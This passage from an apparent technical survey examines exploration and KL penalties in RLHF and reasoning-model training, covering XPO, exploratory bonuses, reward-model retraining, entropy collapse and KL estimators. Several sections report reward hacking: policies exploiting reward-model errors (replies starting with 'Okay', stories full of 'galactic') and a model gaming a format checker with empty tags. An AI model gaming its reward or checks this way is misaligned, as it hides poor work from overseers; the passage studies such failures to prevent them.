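$\beta\log Z$ is the maximum of the KL-penalised objective, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]$ is its value for the reference model. The left side is therefore the improvement over the reference model predicted by the policy's implied rewards. Lowering $\log\pi(\tilde y)$ raises the right side, so among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO selects one with a large predicted improvement. If the prediction is wrong, later labels will provide evidence against it. XPO thus rewards forward KL from the reference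 model, while DPO's $\beta$ still comes from a penalty on reverse KL.

XPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to $C/\epsilon^2$ to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum. The coverability $C$ is the largest probability ratio between any policy and the best single data distribution. In the two-response example, $C$ is at most 2 however rarely the reference model gives the better response, because a data distribution can give each response probability 1/2. The guarantee also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The guarantee assumes that training finds the exact minimum of a non-convex loss, and Xie and colleagues expect this to become harder as $\beta$ shrinks.

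The XPO experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds, with a preference model in place of human raters. The baseline was the same procedure without XPO's added term.

| Round | AlpacaEval 2.0: DPO | AlpacaEval 2.0: XPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: XPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.27 | 22.14 | 19.2 | 18.7 |
| 2 | 23.68 | 24.65 | 20.1 | 23.2 |
| 3 | 27.33 | 29.35 | 24.9 | 27.2 |

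XPO pulled ahead after the first round, as expected if its labels were more informative. But Xie and colleagues caution that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, more than the final gaps. An earlier model, trained on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt, scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval and 23.1 on Arena-Hard. That simple heuristic used four times as many responses as XPO, so XPO's clearest advantage may be that it needs fewer.

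### Bonuses that cancel out

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, found a flaw in the theory behind such bonuses. The usual formulation trains the reward model to fit the comparisons and also to make the best attainable value of the penalised objective as high as possible:

$$\min_r\Big\{\text{Bradley–Terry loss}(r) - c\,\max_\pi J(\pi,r)\Big\}$$

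With the ordinary KL penalty, the maximum is $\beta\log Z$. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt raises this maximum by the same amount, but doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss or the optimal policy. Li and colleagues prove that training with this bonus leads to the same policies as training without it.

The bonus does harm under some other penalties. Under a forward KL penalty, it becomes $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$, which is largest when the policy equals the reference model. Up to a constant, this is the negative of XPO's added term. Li and colleagues extend the result to other penalties, including Jensen–Shannon and chi-squared.

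Li and colleagues conclude that existing KL-regularised bonuses steer exploration back towards the reference model. This is too strong for the ordinary KL penalty, because their lemma shows only that the bonus has no effect and so leaves the penalty's pull towards the reference model unopposed. The conclusion also does not apply to XPO in practice, because XPO measures rewards relative to the reference model's responses. This removes the arbitrary constant, and Li and colleagues accept that the resulting bonus is optimistic.

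Their condition for optimism is that the bonus must push a response's probability up more strongly the more rarely earlier policies gave that response. In practice, they use the reference model in place of those policies. The General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) is a family of terms that satisfy this condition. The simplest one for KL subtracts $\pi(\tilde y|x)$, the policy's probability for a response that the reference model gave, and another adds $1/\pi(\tilde y|x)$. They apply the bonus only to rejected responses, so that preferred ones do not become less likely. However, the bonus favors rare responses, and the reward model is not necessarily uncertain about those.

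They compared these bonuses over three rounds of training with the KL penalty. The win rates are against each starting model on held-out prompts.

| Method | Mistral 7B, win rate | Llama 3 8B, win rate | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Llama 3 8B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% | 25.7 | 67.6 |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% | | |
| GEB, π | 81.0% | 74.3% | 28.3 | 69.2 |
| GEB, 1/π | 80.0% | 74.8% | 26.1 | 68.4 |
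| GEB, arctanh(1−π) | 79.7% | 75.0% | 24.9 | 71.0 |

Most of the gains are 1 to 3 points, about the size of the seed variation that Xie and colleagues reported. In three of the four tests with forward KL or Hellinger penalties, the uncorrected bonus did worse than no bonus, by up to 3.6 points, which fits the theory. Variety barely changed, with 84.2% of four-word sequences distinct under DPO and 84.2% to 84.5% under the three new bonuses.

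The gains were larger on hard mathematics. Li and colleagues kept 12,000 problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had failed to solve in two attempts. After training on these, the model solved 57.8% of OlympiadBench problems within 16 attempts with DPO and 64.6% to 65.8% with the new bonuses. The corresponding figures for the 2025 AIME competition were 23.2% and 28.2% to 29.5%. This is evidence that the bonuses help with search, but not that they improve a reward model, because an automatic checker judged the answers.

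### Choosing which responses to compare

A comparison reveals only the difference between two responses' rewards, so a policy can try a response whose reward is uncertain and still waste the label by pairing that response with a poorly chosen one. Li and Yan (2025) construct small examples of this in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*.

VPO, a method related to XPO, draws both responses from the current policy. Suppose one of three responses has a true reward of 1 and the other two have rewards of 0, and VPO measures uncertainty relative to the good one. If the good response does not come up at the start, the other two remain uncertain relative to it. Optimism then favours both, so people keep comparing them with each other. With a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays half a point below the optimum for $\tfrac12\exp(R/\beta)$ rounds,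 where $R$ is the largest reward the model allows. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, that is about 240 million rounds.

XPO avoids this by pairing each new response with one from the reference model, but that works badly when the reference model is poor. Suppose the reference model nearly always gives a response with a reward of 0, while two rare responses have rewards of 10 and 8. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the response with reward 10 loses to the usual response once in 22,000 comparisons, and the one with reward 8 loses once in 3,000. Telling the two apart this way would take thousands of labels, whereas the better one wins 88% of the time when they are compared directly. The exponential factor in XPO's guarantee is consistent with this difficulty.

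Li and Yan instead pair a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy. Their bound on regret, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds, grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, or about $T^{0.51}$ at $\beta=0.05$, and depends only polynomially on the other quantities. But the proof covers a fixed list of responses to a single prompt, and the bound grows at least as fast as the square of the list's length, so we can infer little from it about performance on text. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) obtains regret guarantees from randomised exploration instead of optimism, and delays updates so that people can label many comparisons in parallel.

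Asghari and colleagues directly choose which pair of responses to have labeled. Their reward model has an ensemble of 100 small output networks. For each prompt, they draw 16 responses and request a label for the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the ensemble. This variance measures only the model's uncertainty about what people prefer, so the method avoids pairs for which the networks agree that people would be evenly split.

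The experiments used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and simulated the raters with a larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched offline RLHF with 200,000 labels, all on the starting model's responses. Online training on randomly chosen pairs also did much better than offline training, so part of the gain came from fresh responses rather than the use of uncertainty. The paper also projects that a million labels would match a billion offline ones, but this extrapolates a fitted curve far beyond the data. The same simulator supplied the labels and judged the results, so the experiment shows that the policy learns the simulator's preferences faster but doesn't test whether people share them.

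### What the KL penalty does for sample efficiency

The KL penalty can reduce the number of labels needed, though not by making the policy explore. Without a penalty, the number of samples needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum generally grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves that for the KL-penalised objective it grows only as $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ once $\epsilon$ is small, and that no method can do better in general.

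The improvement comes from the curvature that the penalty adds to the objective. If $\Delta$ is the error in the estimated reward, then

$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]$$

where the average is over a policy that is optimal for a blend of the true and estimated rewards. The older analysis bounds the shortfall by the average error itself, up to a constant. With an error of 0.01 everywhere and $\beta=0.05$, the new bound is 0.002 and the older one 0.02. Squared error shrinks in proportion to the number of samples, whereas the error itself shrinks only with the square root.

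The faster rate helps only when $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\beta$. Ignoring constants, with $\beta=0.05$, it reduces the number of samples required from 10,000 to 2,000 at $\epsilon=0.01$ but offers no advantage at $\epsilon=0.1$.

The target is the optimum of the penalised objective, not the highest true reward. Suppose the reference model gives the best response once in a million times, and every other response has a true reward half a point lower. At $\beta=0.05$, the target policy gives the best response only about 2% of the time, so a learner can reach the target and still rarely give it. Bringing the target within $\epsilon$ of the highest true reward generally requires $\beta$ to shrink along with $\epsilon$, and the rate then returns to $1/\epsilon^2$.

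Zhao and colleagues also assume that the reference model covers the possible responses well. Their coverage coefficient $D^2$ compares the largest disagreement between two candidate reward models on any response with their average disagreement on the reference model's responses. Coverage adds a separate term of about $D^2/\beta^2$ to the number of samples needed, and this term does not grow as $\epsilon$ shrinks. But if the reference model gives the better of two responses with probability $p$, then $D^2$ grows like $1/p$. In the example of Xie and colleagues, where $p$ is tiny, this term dominates and the KL penalty does not help.

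### Retraining the reward model

New labels are useful only if the reward model learns from them without developing new faults. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labelling, reward model training and PPO. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses to 1,000 prompts. The KL weight was only 0.0001, so the penalty hardly restrained the policy.

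In the first round, gold reward became negative beyond a KL of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL when each round restarted from the fine-tuned model. This was true even when the reward models were trained on only the newest 1,000 labels. Since these models had no more data than in the first round, the improvement must have come from labelling the responses of a more recent policy. Training on all the labels so far worked better. Gains shrank after three rounds and some overoptimization remained, which roughly fits Gao and colleagues' untested prediction that the benefit of retraining grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

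Restarting each round from the fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. The policy's entropy had fallen, and better labels did not restore the variety it needed to benefit from them.

Retraining can even strengthen errors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse a policy that produces its reward model's future training data. In a simplified setting where raters report the true reward $r^*$ directly, a policy that took retraining into account would maximise

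$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - k(x,y)\,\big(r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)\big)$$

where $k$ measures how much retraining on this response would shift the scores of the policy's responses in general. When $k$ is positive, the second term lowers the reward of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones. Ordinary RLHF omits the term, so the policy exploits overrated responses, which then fill the next training set. In their experiments with small networks, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. Gauthier and colleagues report that a penalty approximating the missing term prevented collapse in simulations and with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Their theory assumes that the reward model's loss has a single minimum, which is not true of large networks.

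A more realistic test was also discouraging. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model as a clinical counsellor against a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In a separate creative writing task, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic".

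They collected 20 such habits from the counselling task and built about 15,000 comparisons that favoured replies without them. They added these to the 30,000 original comparisons and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. A new policy trained against it again improved and then deteriorated on MindEval, an outside test of counselling, while its reward kept rising. Most of the new policy's bad habits were new. They retrained the reward model only once. The preferred replies also had to score well under the original reward model, so some of that model's errors probably carried over. Collecting fresh human labels over several rounds might have worked better.

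Baldo and colleagues had more success when they corrected the reward during training. Every five steps, a language model checked 32 of the policy's responses for suspicious patterns and could add a penalty for one of them. A second model checked every response and deducted half a point for each penalty that applied. The final MindEval score was 3.80, against 3.37 with the reward model alone. The method can only penalise a pattern that has already appeared, but it can do so without a new reward model.

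### Exploring with one policy and deploying another

The policy that collects comparisons can differ from the one that users see. Asghari and colleagues collect comparisons by sampling each token from the five most probable, then evaluate a version of the model that always takes the most probable token. Zhao and colleagues gather data first from the reference model and then from an intermediate policy, and output a third policy trained on both sets. The best recipe Wolf and colleagues found likewise keeps each policy's labels but discards the policy.

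This separation removes the conflict over uncertainty, because a developer can use $\mu + c\sigma$ to choose what people label and $\mu - c\sigma$ to train the model for release. In the example above, labelers would compare B with A while users continued to get A. Asghari and colleagues use uncertainty only to choose the pairs, and train the policy on the reward model's point estimate.

Each policy can also have its own weights on entropy and on the KL penalty for diverging from the reference model. The policy that collects responses for labelling can have a high entropy weight and a low KL weight, since a bad response only uses up a label. The released policy can have a higher KL weight, provided that the comparisons include enough responses like its own. Once labelling ends, the reward model is fixed again, and the final training run needs as much protection from the reward model's errors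 as RLHF without exploration does.

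## Training with verifiable rewards, where no learned reward model can be exploited

Some tasks don't need a learned reward model because a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known one or run code against tests. The accuracy of this verifiable reward doesn't depend on how far the policy has moved from the reference model. If the KL penalty has two separate jobs, preserving exploration and keeping the policy where the reward model is reliable, then replacing the reward model with a checker should remove most of the need for the second job without affecting the first. Developers of reasoning models have in effect run this test many times, though rarely with good controls.

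Verifiable rewards are usually simple. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning model, describes a reward of 0.1 for the right format and another 0.9 for a correct answer or for code that passes 20 randomly chosen tests.

Policies can game checkers too. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a model had to write its observations between two tags before answering, but it sometimes left the tags empty. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses repeated the empty tags. Checkers can also be wrong, so Mistral's team discarded problems on which most of a model's solutions agreed with one another but not with the official answer. Still, a developer can read and correct a checker's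 rules, which is much harder with a reward model.

### Entropy collapse

In reasoning training, a policy's entropy often falls sharply early on, its responses to a prompt become nearly identical, and its scores stop improving. Researchers call this entropy collapse and usually measure entropy per token. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the agent stopped exploring.

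With GRPO, the training signal also disappears when all 16 responses to a problem are right or all are wrong, because every reward then equals the group's average and every advantage is zero. A policy that solves a problem half the time almost always produces a mixed group, with both right and wrong responses. A policy that solves it 99% of the time produces mixed groups only 15% of the time, and one that solves it once in 1,000 attempts produces them 1.6% of the time.

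Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that one equation relates entropy $H$ to performance $R$ across many runs in which nobody intervened to control entropy:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Performance is highest when entropy $H$ is zero, where it equals $b-a$, so the gain still available is $a(e^H-1)$. If the equation held for the search agent, its 250 steps would have used up about 65% of the gain available at the start.

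They also explain why entropy falls. If training changes the logits $z$ (the scores that a softmax converts into token probabilities) by a small amount $dz$, the entropy of the next token changes by

$$dH = -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\ dz_a\big)$$

In the simplest case, $dz$ is a step size $\eta$ times the advantage. Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and only the likely one leads to a correct answer, which earns a reward of 1. The advantages are then 0.1 and −0.9, and entropy falls by about $0.2\eta$. If only the rare token leads to a correct answer, entropy rises by the same amount. A competent model's most likely tokens are usually the right ones, so the covariance is mostly positive and entropy declines. The covariance that Cui and colleagues measured matched the actual changes in entropy.

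With $a$ and $b$ fixed, the equation predicts lower performance at higher entropy, so an intervention that raises entropy can improve performance only if it also changes these constants.

### What developers used instead of the penalty

DAPO omits the KL penalty, arguing that it is unnecessary because a model that learns long reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. It still had to address entropy collapse, which it attributes partly to PPO's clipping, also used in GRPO. With the usual limit of 0.2, once a token's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.012 in one batch, the objective stops rewarding further increases. For a token with probability 0.9, the ceiling is 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability, so clipping doesn't limit its increase.

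Their remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit to 0.28. A token that reaches the limit in every batch now goes from a probability of 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22. A token that already has a probability of 0.9 is unaffected. The change therefore mainly speeds up updates that raise entropy by reinforcing rare but successful tokens. The developers left the lower limit at 0.2 because a looser one would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens down to zero.

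They added their techniques one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

| Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring responses cut off for length | 36% |
| + Clip-Higher | 38% |
| + gradual penalty for excessive length | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + replacing groups that are all right or all wrong | 50% |

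Clip-Higher added only two points, less than one of the competition's 30 problems is worth, while replacing the uninformative groups added eight. These gains might differ if the techniques were added in another order. No row of the table tests removing the KL penalty on its own, so DAPO is evidence that training can succeed without the penalty, but not that removing it helped.

Mistral's team tried the penalty and found that it "primarily hinders training". They also thought it did not justify keeping a second model in memory. An alternative was to use a moving average of the policy's weights as the reference, but they found it simpler to adjust the upper clipping limit by hand, between 0.26 and 0.28. For a smaller model that started with much lower entropy, they used 0.3.

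An entropy bonus worked poorly for them when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the same coefficient on two datasets. On mathematics alone, entropy fell despite the bonus, while on mathematics and code together it rose excessively. A higher clipping limit maintained entropy in the first case and let it decline in the second. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, also describe a fixed bonus as unstable across tasks and models, and propose a coefficient that adapts during training. The instability probably arises because the bonus favours randomness regardless of the reward, so its effect on entropy depends on how strongly the data counteract it, whereas a clipping limit does not itself favour randomness.

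Developers who dropped the reference term still needed another way to maintain entropy, as one would expect if preserving exploration is separate from keeping the policy where the reward model is reliable. But a KL penalty can also be used to maintain entropy. Cui and colleagues proposed two methods that act only on tokens with high covariance, where entropy falls fastest. Clip-Cov limits the updates to these tokens, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. The documentation for verl, an open training library, gives their results for Qwen2.5 models (*Recipe*, 2025).

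| Method | 7B, average of seven tests | 32B, average of seven tests | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 84.2 |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 87.0 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 84.6 |

Clip-Higher greatly improved the larger model's results on the competition but lowered its score on the easier MATH-500. KL-Cov had the best averages, and its entropy was more than ten times as high as GRPO's after GRPO's levelled off. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Bunch* (2026) also finds that controlling entropy on about 5% of tokens is enough to sustain varied reasoning.

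### Evidence for a small penalty

*RETOOLSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case for keeping the ordinary penalty. It trained models to answer questions by querying databases and compared two runs of a small Gemma 4 model, one without a KL penalty and one with a penalty weight of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 without the penalty and from 0.40 to 0.20 with it. Without the penalty, entropy collapsed within 40 steps and accuracy stalled, while the other run was still improving after step 100.

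Final accuracy was 2.09 percentage points higher with the penalty, or about 32 more correct answers on the 1,534 test questions. The training set-up already included DAPO's higher clipping limit, so the penalty seems to have helped beyond what the limit alone provided. However, they report only one run with the penalty and one without, and the gain is small enough that a second seed might change it. The schedule keeps entropy higher while the policy is learning and lower at the end, which is close to what was suggested in the debate over Bayesian inference.

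Kakkar and colleagues' 31-billion-parameter model started with an entropy of 0.17, which fell to between 0.02 and 0.08. Typically, no more than 15 of the 192 groups they sampled at each step contained both better and worse responses. They think the low starting entropy partly explains why reinforcement learning helped this model less.

Other results are mixed. In the visual-spatial experiments, training collapsed easily without a penalty, and a penalty weight of 0.0001 prevented this, although the researchers suspect that their task is unusual. NVIDIA also kept a penalty of that size in its long runs to sustain entropy. But Lambert reports that *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for agents that work in a command-line terminal, omits the penalty after tests in which a small one made collapse less severe but lowered the reward. He says GLM-5 and the recent Kimi models don't use one either. He attributes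 this to tool use, where the main danger over 20 or more turns is a mismatch between the policy being updated and the one that generated the responses. A penalty towards the initial model doesn't address this mismatch.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) finds that a KL penalty weight of 0.005 delays collapse but does not prevent it. This is a harder test of the penalty than training with verifiable rewards, because the rewards come from the model's own confidence, not a checker, and the policy can raise them just by becoming more certain.

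A KL penalty can also fail to prevent collapse when the checker is perfectly accurate. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) studies models that can decline to answer and are penalized for errors. Suppose the reference model abstains 5% of the time and loses 0.2 points per question on average. Always abstaining scores zero and has a KL divergence of $\log 20$, or about 3 nats, so its reward after the KL penalty is higher than the starting policy's whenever $\beta$ is below 0.067, as it typically is. Forward KL would prevent complete collapse because it grows without limit as the policy stops answering.

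The ordinary KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model, so it is less likely than a plain entropy bonus to raise entropy too much, as the bonus did at Mistral. None of these experiments compared the two directly at equal strength.

### Relaxing the penalty at critical tokens

A penalty can also be strong at some tokens and weak at others. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, trained a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters to add numbers step by step, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add numbers one or two digits longer. Most of its mistakes came at a few tokens where it had to process the extra digit and tended to treat the number as shorter. The model was much less certain at these critical tokens than elsewhere, and a wrong choice there almost always led to a wrong answer.

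They multiplied the log ratio at each token by a power of the reference model's certainty:

$$\left(\frac{H_{\max}-H(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{H_{\max}}\right)^{k}\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

With $k=10$, a token keeps 90% of the penalty when the reference model's certainty is 0.99, but only 0.6% when it is 0.6. The policy can then explore where the reference model is unsure without losing the format and arithmetic it already knows.

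The method did significantly better than the standard penalty, over a wide range of exponents, for a model pretrained on numbers of up to seven digits and then trained on eight-digit numbers. Under the standard penalty, the probability of the correct choice at critical tokens often rose and then fell back to its original level. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't help when the reference model is confidently wrong, because the penalty then stays at full strength. The task is also tiny, and their main comparison doesn't show whether removing the penalty would have worked as well.

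*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) takes a similar approach on reasoning tasks. It applies a KL penalty to low-entropy tokens, more strongly where the covariance is high, and does not penalize high-entropy tokens.

### Where the code applies the penalty

Some of the disagreement about the penalty may come from differences in how it is implemented. InstructGPT's code subtracted the log ratio from the reward. GRPO instead adds an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss and differentiates that estimate. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the two methods can update the policy in quite different directions.

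It compares two estimators. With $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ for a sampled token, they are

$$K_1 = -\log\rho, \qquad K_3 = \rho - 1 - \log\rho$$

$K_1$ and $K_3$ both average to the KL divergence, but $K_3$ is never negative and usually fluctuates less. Suppose the reference model assigns two tokens a probability of 50% each, and the policy assigns them 80% and 20%. $K_1$ is 0.47 for the first token and −0.92 for the second, while $K_3$ is 0.10 and 0.58. Both average 0.19 when weighted by the policy's probabilities.

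The correct gradient is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\nabla\log\pi$, and subtracting $K_1$ from the reward produces it. Putting $K_1$ in the loss produces the average of $\nabla\log\pi$, which is zero, so the penalty only adds noise. Subtracting $K_3$ from the reward can be worse, because it can push the policy further from the reference model. In the example, it does this by deducting more from the token that the policy already underuses. Putting $K_3$ in the loss pulls the policy back toward the reference model, but as a forward KL penalty at each token instead of the usual reverse KL.

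The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with each version and with weights from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator and placement | Average effect | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ in the reward | Correct reverse KL gradient | Stable |
| $K_1$ in the loss | None | Unstable at many weights |
| $K_3$ in the reward | Biased gradient | Partial or complete collapse at every weight |
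| $K_3$ in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

Putting $K_1$ in the reward produced better models than putting $K_3$ in the loss. At a weight of 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions, which were not part of training. Llama's were 16% and 4% higher. Raising the weight lowered performance with both stable versions, so a penalty can hurt even when it is correct.

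Mistral's finding that the penalty hinders training and the improvement that Kakkar and colleagues measured both concerned a KL term in the loss. Neither group tested the version that did best in this study. The study's researchers also found that training on responses from much older versions of the policy was unstable without a penalty, and that a penalty weight of 0.005 stabilised it. Again, only $K_1$ in the reward and $K_3$ in the loss worked.

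### Preserving earlier abilities

Even with a perfect checker, there is still reason to keep the policy near the reference model. Dymetman points out that with $\beta=0$ the objective does not involve the base model, so the policy can forget what that model could do. A mathematics checker, for example, will not penalise a policy for getting worse at following instructions.

Removing the KL penalty has often done little damage to a model's other abilities. After Magistral Medium was trained without one, its score on Mistral's function-calling test rose from 87.2 to 87.4, and its instruction-following score rose from 86.8 to 87.4. Its accuracy on MMMU, a test that combines images and text, rose by 5 points to 70%, although training used only text. Lambert explains that learning from its own responses already biases a policy towards solutions close to where it started. He cites a visual navigation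 study that changed how the task described directions. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, whereas supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%.

But Mistral did see one kind of drift in early experiments, when the model's responses often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The team fixed this by translating a tenth of the English problems into other languages and adding 0.1 points to the reward when the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. This kind of fix works for a fault that somebody has noticed and can measure. A reference penalty is less precise but can also limit changes nobody thought to check for, at least on the kinds of prompt used in training.

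### What transfers to learned rewards

Entropy collapse should occur with a learned reward as it does with a checker, because the covariance depends on the advantages, whether or not they are correct. Replacing groups in which every response scores the same should therefore help too, although a reward model rarely gives exactly equal scores. The analysis of estimators also applies unchanged, and it matters more in RLHF. Forward KL treats rare and extremely rare responses almost the same, so reusing GRPO's standard penalty with a reward model may give much less protection from rare, overrated responses than InstructGPT's form with the same $\beta$.

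The success of training without a reference term does not transfer to learned reward models. Lambert likewise attributes the penalty's smaller role with verifiable rewards to their being much less prone to overoptimization. A higher clipping limit lets the policy adopt rewarded rare tokens sooner, which carries a different risk with a learned reward model. A token rewarded by a checker has usually helped to produce a correct answer, whereas a reward model may have rewarded the token because of an error in the model.

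The same difference may explain why two methods treat important tokens in opposite ways. Vassoyan and colleagues relax the penalty where a choice decides the outcome and the reference model is uncertain. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), which learns from human preferences, tightens it on the tokens that contribute most to the reward, because the policy gains the most from exploiting errors there.
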